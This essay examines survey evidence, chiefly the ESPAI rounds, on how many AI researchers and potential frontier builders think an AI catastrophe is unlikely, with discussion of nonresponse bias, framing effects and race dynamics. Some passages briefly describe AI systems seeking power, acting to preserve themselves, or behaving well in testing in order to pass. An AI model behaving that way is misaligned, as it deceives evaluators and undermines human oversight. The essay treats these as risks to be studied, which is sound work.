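# How many AI researchers and developers think an AI catastrophe is unlikely

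## Why the share of unworried builders matters

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about whether AI could cause a disaster for all of humanity. The worst outcomes they consider are human extinction and a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power over the future. The term "extinction-level outcome" covers both. In the scenario worried researchers describe most often, AI systems that can plan acquire goals their developers never intended and gain power in pursuit of those goals. Some people in the field put the probability of an extinction-level outcome well above 10%, while others put it at zero.

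Public discussion often reduces this disagreement to one typical figure, such as the median of 5% from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a repeated survey of published researchers. But several companies train the most capable models, and each decides for itself what to train and release, so a typical figure is less useful than it would be if the field decided by vote. If such a system were dangerous enough, a single builder going ahead would be enough to cause a disaster. The views of the least worried may then matter more than the view in the middle, so we need to know how many of the people able to build such a system think the danger is small.

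The share of unworried builders matters to the extent that they might be wrong. If their low estimates are right, it matters little how many people hold them, and an unworried builder gives the world a useful product.

"Able to build" also rules out most people who answer surveys. A capable builder is a person or organisation with the staff, computing power and authority to train or release a frontier AI system, one of the most capable of its time. A professor who puts the risk at zero but has no data centre does not qualify, and neither does an engineer who could do the technical work but cannot order the training run. Few qualify now, but the number may grow. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that once some actors can create dangerous systems, a growing number of others will be able to unless someone works to prevent it. He expects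 these actors' beliefs, values and incentives to vary widely without substantial coordination.

Careless companies can also be capable. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the examples of Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Both were giants of competitive industries and remain so. But two cases don't show how often carelessness and capability go together, and Carlsmith notes that social responsibility also correlates with access to talent and resources. So the share of unworried people among capable builders could be higher or lower than the share among researchers at large.

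### What a median hides

Suppose that someone asks two groups of ten people for the probability of an extinction-level outcome from AI, and gets these invented answers.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers (%) | 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50 |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 5% | about 12% |
| Answers under 5% | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Answers under 1% | none | 4 of 10 |
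| Answers of exactly zero | none | 2 of 10 |

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, or the point halfway between the middle two if there is an even number of answers. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. The share below a threshold is the fraction of answers under a chosen figure. An answer under 5% counts as a low estimate, but as the table shows, that label can cover both a person who says 4% and a person who says zero. The shares under 1% and at exactly zero therefore deserve separate attention.

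The median doesn't depend on how far the other answers are from the middle. Changing both zeros in Group B to fours would leave it unchanged. The mean would change, but it can be more misleading for this purpose because a few high answers pull it up. Group B's mean is more than twice Group A's, which makes Group B look more worried, even though it contains everyone who thinks the danger is negligible.

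A median of 5% means that anywhere from none to half of the answers could be below 5%. It doesn't show how many of those answers are close to zero.

### The few who want destruction and the many who do not

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a general version of the problem. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball, meaning that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation can fall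 well short of extinction, since he defines it as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. First, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns. Second, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Third, people and states act from a wide range of motives. Most of these are familiar, such as money, power and status, but a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would act to destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

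Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) describes a rough converse, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that civilisation-ending capabilities of this kind are extremely unlikely ever to turn up, even if policing and governance stay as they are. Nielsen held that view implicitly for most of his life, and doubts that most people in advanced science and technology have seriously grappled with the alternative. A low estimate of the risk from AI might therefore be either a considered judgement about AI or an old assumption about technology in general.

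The apocalyptic residual, the small number of people who would destroy civilisation if they could, matters most where destruction is easy. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. If even one person in a million were willing to do so, cities would be destroyed. Frontier AI is different as long as building it takes enormous computing power and a large skilled staff, because someone who openly wanted to end civilisation would have trouble hiring the engineers.

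A builder who wants a good outcome and thinks the danger is small can state the aim openly, raise money for it and recruit people who share it. Threats of punishment do little to deter someone who sees nothing wrong with the project. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists ways a dangerous system might come into use, including deliberate deployment by people indifferent to human survival or by developers persuaded by morally confusing arguments. A builder who has thought about the risk and puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.5% may fit neither description.

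In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković warns against treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed list of people. He argues that it is more useful to ask which experiences put someone on the list, and he largely blames totalitarianism. The same warning applies to unworried builders, perhaps more strongly, because a belief about probability should respond to evidence, while the residual's wish for destruction need not. An alarming test result could raise a builder's estimate of catastrophe from 0.5% to 20%, and a run of good results could do the reverse.

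Unworried builders could cause what Bostrom calls a Type-0 disaster, in which a technology with a hidden risk causes devastation by default, although nobody intends it. He introduces the idea with the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. American scientists had calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, because they assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute to the reaction. Both contributed, and the yield was 15 megatons. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller had wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and colleagues calculated that it would not. If that calculation had been wrong and the atmosphere had been flammable, human history would have ended in 1945. Bostrom observes that a Type-0 disaster can happen when normally responsible people go ahead after an ordinary amount of scrutiny.

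Bostrom's description of a Type-0 case fits unworried AI builders well, except that the risk from AI is not hidden; people argue about it constantly. He stipulates that the key actors in a Type-0 case would choose to proceed even if they were well coordinated, because they have misjudged the harm. With AI, if most builders were worried and could bind the rest, the project would stop. An unworried minority can therefore do harm only where nobody can overrule it. This is when the "unilateralist's curse" applies, the tendency for a harmful action to happen more often when any one of several well-meaning actors can take it alone.

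### Three reasons for going ahead

Some people build a risky system without believing it is safe. Bostrom illustrates this with a variation on the story of the atmosphere, in which the calculations left a 1% chance of ignition and ten more years of study would have settled the matter. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but they could have decided to run the test for fear that Hitler might not wait. Bostrom classes this as a different kind of vulnerability, Type-2a, in which powerful actors have incentives to do the destructive thing, and he puts a race to build superintelligent machines in the same class. To an observer on the ground, such a disaster would look the same as one caused by builders who thought their system was safe. The two differ in what the builders believed and what they would have done if their rivals had stopped.

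A builder may go ahead because they think the risk is low, because they are willing to accept a risk they think is high, or because they expect others to build the system anyway. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction between what decision-makers believe about a system's safety and the costs and benefits they weigh. He lists profit and the wish to keep up with a competitor among the incentives to deploy.

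Carlsmith points out that developers will not knowingly release a system that misbehaves in obvious ways, since it would be useless to them. They will be tempted to release systems that performed well in testing, whether because the systems are safe, because the tests missed something, or because the systems behaved well in order to pass. Diligent developers can therefore judge the risk to be low even when a system is dangerous.

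How much risk people will accept is separate from how likely they think a catastrophe is. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development. He gave his own as 2%, arguing that much else threatens humanity and AI might help against it. The mathematician Olle Häggström discusses the term in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) and objects to applying such a number to each release separately. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for the next, and for every competitor's models. If the risks are independent, extinction becomes more likely than survival after 35 such releases.

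Under the simplest rule, a builder goes ahead if they think the probability of catastrophe is lower than the highest probability they would tolerate. If everyone in the two invented groups had Aaronson's tolerance of 2%, four members of Group B would go ahead and nobody in Group A would. If everyone's tolerance were 10%, all ten members of Group A would go ahead, compared with six in Group B. Most people's tolerance must therefore be low for the share with near-zero estimates to be a good guide to who would build.

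*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to show that the size of a disaster can drop out of a builder's decision when the builder expects others to build anyway. In a simplified version, let *p* be the probability that the system brings ruin, *D* the loss that ruin inflicts on everyone, *W* the value of finishing first and *L* the value of finishing second. Going ahead is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. Waiting while a rival builds an equally dangerous system is worth (1 − *p*)*L* − *pD*. The difference is (1 − *p*)(*W* − *L*), which does not depend on *D*. A builder who is certain that the rival will build, and who prefers finishing first to finishing second, will therefore go ahead however terrible the disaster would be, even if both builders clearly understand the danger.

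This argument assumes that the rival is certain to build. If the rival would build only with probability *q*, going ahead adds an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*pD*, and when *D* is enormous, even a small doubt about the rival can outweigh the prize. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also challenges the assumption, arguing that racing itself makes opponents more likely to race. Bostrom replies to "somebody else will" that a developer whose work made no difference to the date of an invention would be wasting time and money, while one whose work does make a difference cannot use the excuse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between states. Pausing becomes the rational choice in that model once the risk passes a threshold, provided that a state considers ruin worse than losing. But when the rivals are nearly level, under some conditions both will race even though they expect ruin.

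Real builders can have more than one of these reasons at once. If Anyone Builds It cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe at 10 to 25%. That is not a low estimate, but his company still builds frontier systems. The page acknowledges that Anthropic may think competitors leave it no choice, in which case its conduct is weak evidence of how much risk Amodei would accept without competitors.

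Experimental evidence supports the same conclusion. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent, and also measured their attitudes to risk. Those attitudes did not significantly predict later unsafe choices once the analysis accounted for how the opponent had played and who was ahead. The analysis was exploratory and the setting was a laboratory game, so it cannot establish what motivates the heads of AI companies. It does give a reason not to infer builders' beliefs or appetite for risk from their decision to build, so finding out how many think the danger is small requires asking them.

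## What surveys of published AI researchers show

The 2023 round of ESPAI has the most detailed data on how many published AI researchers have low estimates. In that survey, 42.2% of respondents gave less than a 5% chance that the long-run effects of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", about 20% gave between 5% and 10%, and 38% gave 10% or more.

The research group AI Impacts has run the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who leads it, wrote in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the 2024 results were "coming soon". The newest published answers were then two years old.

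### The people and the questions

The organisers invite people who have recently published at leading AI venues, rather than picking experts by reputation. In 2022 they invited a random half of the previous year's authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the top machine-learning conferences, and 738 people took part. In 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach from five conferences and a journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 authors, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues write in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that, as far as they know, this was the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work.

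Anyone with a recent paper at one of these venues qualifies, whether they work at a company or a university, so few respondents are likely to be capable builders.

The most relevant question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents must assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and consider its overall impact on humanity "in the long run". They then assign probabilities totalling 100% to five outcomes, which are "extremely good", good on balance, roughly neutral, bad on balance and "extremely bad". The question gives rapid growth in human flourishing as an example of an "extremely good" outcome and human extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" one.

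Because respondents have to assume that HLMI will exist, their answers leave out any doubt about whether it will. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that HLMI will ever exist, and an 8% chance that the outcome is "extremely bad" if it does. Their overall probability of that outcome is 4%, which would count as a low estimate, but their survey answer of 8% is above the threshold. The five-outcome question may therefore miss some people who think the overall danger is small.

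The phrase "extremely bad" is also rather open, since extinction is only the example in brackets. In 2022 AI Impacts added questions specifically about extinction-level outcomes. The general one asks how likely it is that future progress in AI will wipe out humanity or cause an equally lasting and serious loss of human power. A loss-of-control version gives the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" instead. In 2023 the organisers added a version of the general question that ends "within the next 100 years".

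Every respondent gets the five-outcome question and one randomly chosen extinction question. In 2023 about half answered the general version of the extinction question and a quarter answered each of the others. The numbers are smaller because of this random assignment, not because people skipped a question they disliked. Each group is a random sample of the respondents, so the organisers can compare the wordings. Nearly everyone who took part gave two probabilities for something like human extinction.

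### The answers in 2023

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the results for the 2,704 people who answered the five-outcome question.

| Long-run impact of HLMI | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 23% |
| Good on balance | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad on balance | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 9% |

Each person's answers had to add up to 100%, so the means do too. The medians don't, because the person in the middle for one outcome is usually not in the middle for another.

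AI Impacts reports, separately from the table, that 57.8% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 5%. The remaining 42.2%, about 1,140 people, gave it less than 5%. If the respondents were a random sample of the field, the true share would probably be within about two percentage points of 42.2%. This margin doesn't account for researchers who ignored the invitation and may have held different views.

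The mean of 9% is a poor guide to this group's views because it comes mostly from people with higher estimates. Even if all 1,140 had answered just under 5%, they would have contributed only about two of the nine percentage points.

Counting optimists would greatly overstate the number of researchers who think the danger is small. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance. Optimists who gave less than 5% therefore made up about 35% of all respondents, or roughly five in six of those with estimates that low. The same caution applies to a 2023 survey by The Generation Lab, which Grace and colleagues cite. It found that 72% of 216 computer science professors were "somewhat" or "extremely" optimistic about where AI would end up, but an optimist may still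 think there is a 10% chance of disaster.

The extinction questions produced answers at least as worried as those to the five-outcome question.

| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The last column must include people who answered exactly 10%. Grace and colleagues describe these shares in one place as people who gave "at least" 10% and in another as people who gave more than 10%, a difference that could matter because 10% is a popular round number. In the loss-of-control version, the share was 51% and the median was exactly 10%. If 51% of answers had been above 10%, the median would have been above 10% too.

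On each of the four questions, fewer than half of respondents gave an estimate below 5%. Grace and colleagues give the exact figure only for the five-outcome question.

Some of the differences between versions are hard to justify. Disaster through loss of control is one kind of disaster caused by AI, so it cannot be more likely than all kinds together, but the people asked about it gave higher answers. The averages on the extinction questions are also well above the 9% average for "extremely bad", although the same people answered both kinds of question. This may be because answers to the five-outcome question must add up to 100%, so a high figure for "extremely bad" leaves less for the other outcomes. The wording affected the mean more than the median, which was 5% on three of the four questions.

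### What a median of 5% means

The most often quoted figure from ESPAI, the median of 5%, is the probability that the middle respondent gave to an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) points out that it does not mean that about 5% of researchers expect such an outcome.

A natural threshold for expecting disaster is a probability of 50% or more. In 2022, 9% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability that high.

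Nearly half of the respondents in 2022 gave a probability of disaster of 10% or more. Misreading the 5% figure as the share of researchers who expect disaster makes researchers look much less worried than they were, because readers may assume that the other 95% see little danger. Few of the respondents who answered 10% or more would say they expected a disaster, since most of them thought it would probably not happen, but people can consider a risk too high to accept without expecting the worst.

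The median answer in 2023 was 5%, but AI researchers do not agree on that figure. At most about a fifth of respondents answered exactly 5%, since about 20% gave answers from 5% to just under 10%. Because 42.2% answered below 5%, at least about 8% must have answered exactly 5% for it to be the median.

The usual definition of a low estimate is one below 5%, which excludes respondents who answered exactly 5%. Including them would raise the share of low estimates from 42% to somewhere between 50% and 62%. Whether a majority of respondents thought the risk was low therefore depends on how we treat people who chose this one round number. I would not read much into the difference between answers of 4% and 5%.

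### How many answered zero

The 42% could be mostly researchers who are mildly worried, and so have some reason to pay for precautions against extinction, or mostly people who put the risk at zero and so have no reason to pay for them.

Grace and colleagues have released the anonymous answers, but their paper does not give the share of respondents who put the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome at exactly zero. In 2023, that share was at most 36%, since the other 64% gave a probability above zero to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad". The true share is probably smaller, because the 36% also includes people who gave zero only to "extremely good".

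This means at least 6% of all respondents gave a low estimate above zero. Based on the published summaries, anywhere from none to about 85% of the people with low estimates could have answered zero.

Some accounts of the 2022 survey say that 25% of respondents answered exactly zero. Neither the paper by Grace and colleagues, which covers the 2022 survey, nor the 2023 AI Impacts essay on the distribution of answers includes that figure. It is consistent with the median answer of 5%, but it is unconfirmed.

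Even an exact count of zeros would not reliably separate people who consider extinction impossible from people who consider it very unlikely and rounded down. Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that she would not be surprised if many of the entries of 0% and 1% stood for tiny fractions of a percent. She notes that such rounding does not affect the median and barely affects the mean.

### Changes between 2016 and 2023

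The median probability respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but the rest of the distribution changed considerably.

AI Impacts found that the share of respondents who gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 50% rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022, the clearest change between those years. The median probability of an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20% to 10% over the same period and stayed at 10% in 2023.

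The mean probability that respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, chance alone would rarely change that share by more than about five points, so the ten-point fall probably reflects a real difference between the two groups of respondents.

The move from two venues to six doesn't seem to explain the calmer views in 2023. Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 58% of the total, held opinions very similar to those of the whole sample. Nor were respondents calmer because they expected HLMI later, since the combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved 13 years closer between the two surveys, from 2060 to 2047.

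The published figures do not show that the share of low estimates grew. A majority gave at least 5% in both years, so fewer than half were in the low group, below 5%, each time, but the paper does not give the group's exact size in 2022. The share at 10% or more could have fallen because people who would once have said 10% now said 5%, which is still outside the low group. The mean could have fallen for the same reason, or because fewer people gave very high answers.

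The extinction questions are little help in tracking the change, because only 149 people answered the general version in 2022 and only 162 answered the version about loss of control. The median answers were 5% and 10% respectively, the same as a year later.

### Are people with low estimates unconcerned?

Answers to other questions in the 2023 survey suggest that many people with low estimates still take the problem seriously. AI Impacts showed some respondents the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable system may pursue a goal that leaves out something people care about, and that it will try to stay in existence and acquire resources to achieve that goal.

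Of the 1,322 people who judged this argument, 5% said the problem it described was not real, 9% said it was real but not important, 32% called it moderately important, and 54% chose one of the two higher ratings. In total, 14% dismissed the argument, compared with the 42% who gave low estimates. The people who saw the argument were randomly selected, so the two shares should describe roughly the same population. Even if everyone who dismissed the argument also had a low estimate, about two-thirds of the people with low estimates must have thought the problem was at least moderately important.

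When AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise research on reducing the risks of AI, 70% of respondents wanted more than at present, 22% wanted about the same and 8% wanted less. At least a quarter of the people with low estimates of the risk must therefore have wanted more. A developer who shared their views might build a frontier system and still spend money on making it safe.

One survey question also suggests a more dismissive attitude. Of 671 respondents, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. But the question covers anyone's concerns, of any kind, so a researcher could think that the public is confused about today's chatbots and still worry about the systems of 2040.

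AI Impacts asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

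The two results are not directly comparable, because choosing the speed that would make respondents most optimistic is different from supporting a slowdown of frontier work. Neither result shows how likely respondents think a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the risk at 1% might want a slowdown to protect jobs, or because they think 1% is far too high for a risk of extinction. If the shift is real, it might come from lower risk tolerance or concern about other harms, with no change in how many people give low estimates.

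### Surveys by other groups

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues invited 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018 to take a survey, and 524 took part. It offered the same five outcomes for HLMI as ESPAI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". According to Grace and colleagues, the median probability for "extremely bad" was only 2%, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on ESPAI's steady 5%.

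The difference between 2% and 5% matters because only 2% counts as a low estimate. The median in the survey by Zhang and colleagues was 2%, so at least half of the respondents answered 2% or less. Answers of 3% or 4% also count as low, so people with low estimates were quite possibly a clear majority. In ESPAI they were a minority.

It is unclear why the results differ. Both teams surveyed researchers from the same two conferences, at least until ESPAI expanded in 2023. A change in opinion would be an odd explanation, because worry would have had to fall between 2016 and 2019 and then return to exactly its old level by 2022. Different kinds of researchers may have chosen to reply to each survey. Either way, the share of published researchers with low estimates could be noticeably above 42%.

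A 2022 survey of researchers who publish on computational methods for handling human language also points to a larger unworried group. Michael and colleagues received answers from 327 of the 6,323 people in their target population. They asked whether it was "plausible" that decisions by AI or machine learning systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed and 64% disagreed.

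An all-out nuclear war could leave many people alive, so this threshold is lower than extinction. Other things being equal, a lower threshold should make people more likely to agree, but nearly two-thirds disagreed. However, the statement covers only disasters this century that result from decisions made by AI systems, which would exclude some of the cases ESPAI respondents may have had in mind.

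The larger difficulty is that researchers may interpret "plausible" differently. One might call a 2% chance plausible because it is too big to ignore. Another might put the chance at 8% and disagree with the statement because they only call something plausible if it has a reasonable chance of happening. The 64% therefore probably includes some people whose estimates are above 5%, and the 36% probably includes some whose estimates are low.

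## How far the low answers can be trusted

Grace and colleagues had working email addresses for 18,459 authors, and the 42% figure describes only the 2,704 who answered the five-outcome question. The other 15,755 may think differently, and those who answered may not have meant exactly what they wrote.

### The people who stayed silent

About 1,140 respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome less than a 5% chance. If all the authors who didn't respond would have answered 5% or more, the share with low estimates would be about 6% of all 18,459 people. If they would all have answered less than 5%, it would be about 92%. Without some assumption about the nonrespondents, the true share could be anywhere between those figures.

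Either extreme would require authors to have decided whether to answer entirely based on their opinion, most of them before seeing any questions. It is more realistic that opinion only partly affected who answered, and the resulting bias is easy to calculate. Let *s* be the measured share of low estimates, 0.422, and suppose people with estimates of 5% or more were *k* times as likely to answer as people with low estimates. The true share of low estimates is then *ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*).

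| Chance of answering for people at 5% or more, relative to people below 5% (*k*) | True share of low estimates |
|---|---|
| One-third | 20% |
| Two-thirds | 33% |
| Equal | 42% |
| 1.5 times | 52% |
| Twice | 59% |
| Three times | 69% |

The true share passes 50% once *k* reaches about 1.4, so a fairly mild imbalance would turn the low group into a majority.

Readers argued about how large the imbalance might be when AI Impacts announced the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. One critic thought that many AI researchers had ignored the survey because they were unconcerned about risk. The critic wrote that nobody could rule this out with a response rate of 15%, and that leading medical journals reject surveys with response rates below about 60%. Another commenter replied that a threefold difference was implausibly large, because the invitation mentioned only progress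 in AI. The largest differences between demographic groups were about 1.5-fold, and the commenter expected differences by opinion to be similar. That would put the true share of low estimates between 33% and 52%.

The organisers could look up non-respondents' workplaces but not their beliefs, so the factor of 1.5 is a guess by analogy.

Grace defends the 15% response rate in her FAQ for AI Impacts. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4%. These comparisons show that 15% is ordinary for a survey of this size, but not that the people who answer such surveys resemble the people who don't. Most of her argument relies on other evidence.

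Before the main survey in 2023, the organisers offered $50 to a random 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone. Payment should reduce bias, because it gives people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part. The critic on the forum suggested offering perhaps $100 to a random sample of 4,000. One of the organisers answered that they had tried $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate", which the critic found hard to believe. Grace still lists much higher payments to some respondents as a way to estimate the remaining bias. If the extra money persuaded reluctant researchers to respond, their answers would give some idea of what other non-respondents think.

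The vague invitation also made it harder, though not impossible, for people to decide whether to respond based on their opinions. The emails included the organisers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have worked out that questions about extinction were likely. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of organisations known for their concern about AI risk, and noticed no systematic difference in response rates, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

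Few people left after seeing the questions. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey in 2023, 492 left without answering anything and another 74 answered something but not the five-outcome question. The share with low estimates among everyone who opened the survey would be 35% if none of these 566 people had low estimates and 52% if all of them did. Disgust at the questions therefore can't have distorted the result much among people who saw them.

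Grace's strongest evidence that campaigners didn't push up the survey's median comes from respondents who said they had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median answer to the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, and people who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to take a survey in order to campaign about it. That median also means that at most half of this group gave estimates below 5%.

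This deals well with the suspicion that worried people flooded the survey. It is weaker against the possibility that firm sceptics stayed away, since they have usually thought about the subject and dismissed it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, for example, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them were written from the perspective of "AI doomers", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

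Grace knows of a few such cases. In 2024 the organisers gave people who didn't want to take part a link for explaining why. Only 12 did, and two of them said they partly wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from other problems. Grace says this view might account for about 10% of refusals, though she doubts it is that many. If it does, and if all of those people would have given low estimates and the other nonrespondents resemble the respondents, the share of low estimates would rise from 42% to 47%.

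Seniority made little difference to how often respondents gave low estimates. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspected that the survey attracted junior researchers and people keen to be heard. She was right about junior researchers, since authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as authors in general. But 41% of the highly cited authors who responded gave low estimates, compared with 42% of the whole sample.

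### The shortage of industry researchers

Grace and colleagues used public information to compare a random sample of 369 respondents with a random sample of 589 non-respondents. The largest difference was that industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

This shortage probably makes little difference for the field as a whole. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% among both industry and academic respondents. If the invented figure of 30 in 100 were right, and low estimates were ten percentage points more common in industry than in academia, adding the missing industry researchers would raise the overall share of low estimates by only about one point.

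The lower response rate among people who did their undergraduate degree in Asia probably had the opposite effect, raising the share of low estimates. They were 84% as likely to respond as authors in general, and their median answer on extinction was 10%, compared with 5% for people who studied in North America or Europe. Women were also less likely to respond, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. But women made up only about a tenth of the authors, so their lower response rate could have only a limited effect on the total.

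The shortage of industry respondents matters more when the question is about developers. Companies that train frontier systems are part of industry, so industry respondents are the survey's closest match to frontier developers, but they are also the group it covered least well. Even a full response from industry wouldn't show what frontier developers think, because the category includes every company whose staff publish at these conferences, and a researcher who improves a retailer's recommendations is grouped with one who trains frontier models.

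Giving each industry answer more weight would correct the balance between industry and academia, but not any differences between the industry researchers who answered and those who didn't. Someone at a frontier developer may have little use for $50, or may prefer not to answer a stranger's questions about whether their employer's product could end humanity. Either reason could keep both worried and unworried people from answering, so it's hard to guess whether the survey overstates or understates concern. The survey also couldn't reach company staff who hadn't recently published at one of the six venues, and these may include executives who approve training runs.

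The industry median of 5% does give one limit. At most half of the industry researchers who answered gave a low estimate.

### Percentages, odds and round numbers

Even if everyone surveyed had responded, what they meant by "5%" would still be unclear. Most people have little practice with very small probabilities, and being asked for a percentage may lead them to give whole numbers.

Ezra Karger and colleagues found this framing effect among the public while working on the 2022 forecasting tournament introduced in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. They asked 912 college graduates for the percentage probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, they first gave people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000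 for dying from lightning over a lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming president of the United States. They then asked people to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

Karger and colleagues both asked for odds and showed people a list of rare events, so it is unclear why the answers changed. The odds format may make tiny probabilities easier to express, or people may have placed extinction somewhere on the list they had just read. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposed separating the two effects by giving one group the rare events as percentages and another group odds with everyday examples, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a six on a die.

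Answers in percentages aren't very stable either. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes an earlier survey that asked people in the United States how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was around 15%, compared with the 2% that Karger and colleagues found with a similar question.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI researchers. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the experts in the tournament because most of them had already thought their views through. That reason is weaker for ESPAI respondents, only about 10% of whom said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

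ESPAI respondents were also sensitive to wording on other subjects, so technical training evidently doesn't protect people from framing effects. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and asked others how likely it was to be feasible by fixed years. Answers to the first question implied a wait of 17 years, and answers to the second implied 34. When the organisers asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the expected date moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two events are nearly the same.

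If answers shifted towards lower numbers, people who wrote 0% or 1% would still have low estimates. Some who wrote 1% would move into the group below 1%, which may be the most willing to build without precautions. Someone who wrote 5% would need only a slight shift to enter the low group.

Even a much smaller effect than the one in the public survey would enlarge the low group. If every 2023 respondent's considered estimate were half of what they wrote, everyone who answered below 10% would belong in that group, and its share would rise from 42% to 62%. If considered estimates were a tenth of the written answers, only people who answered 50% or more would remain outside it. In 2022, 9% of respondents answered that high, so the low group's share for that year would be 91%.

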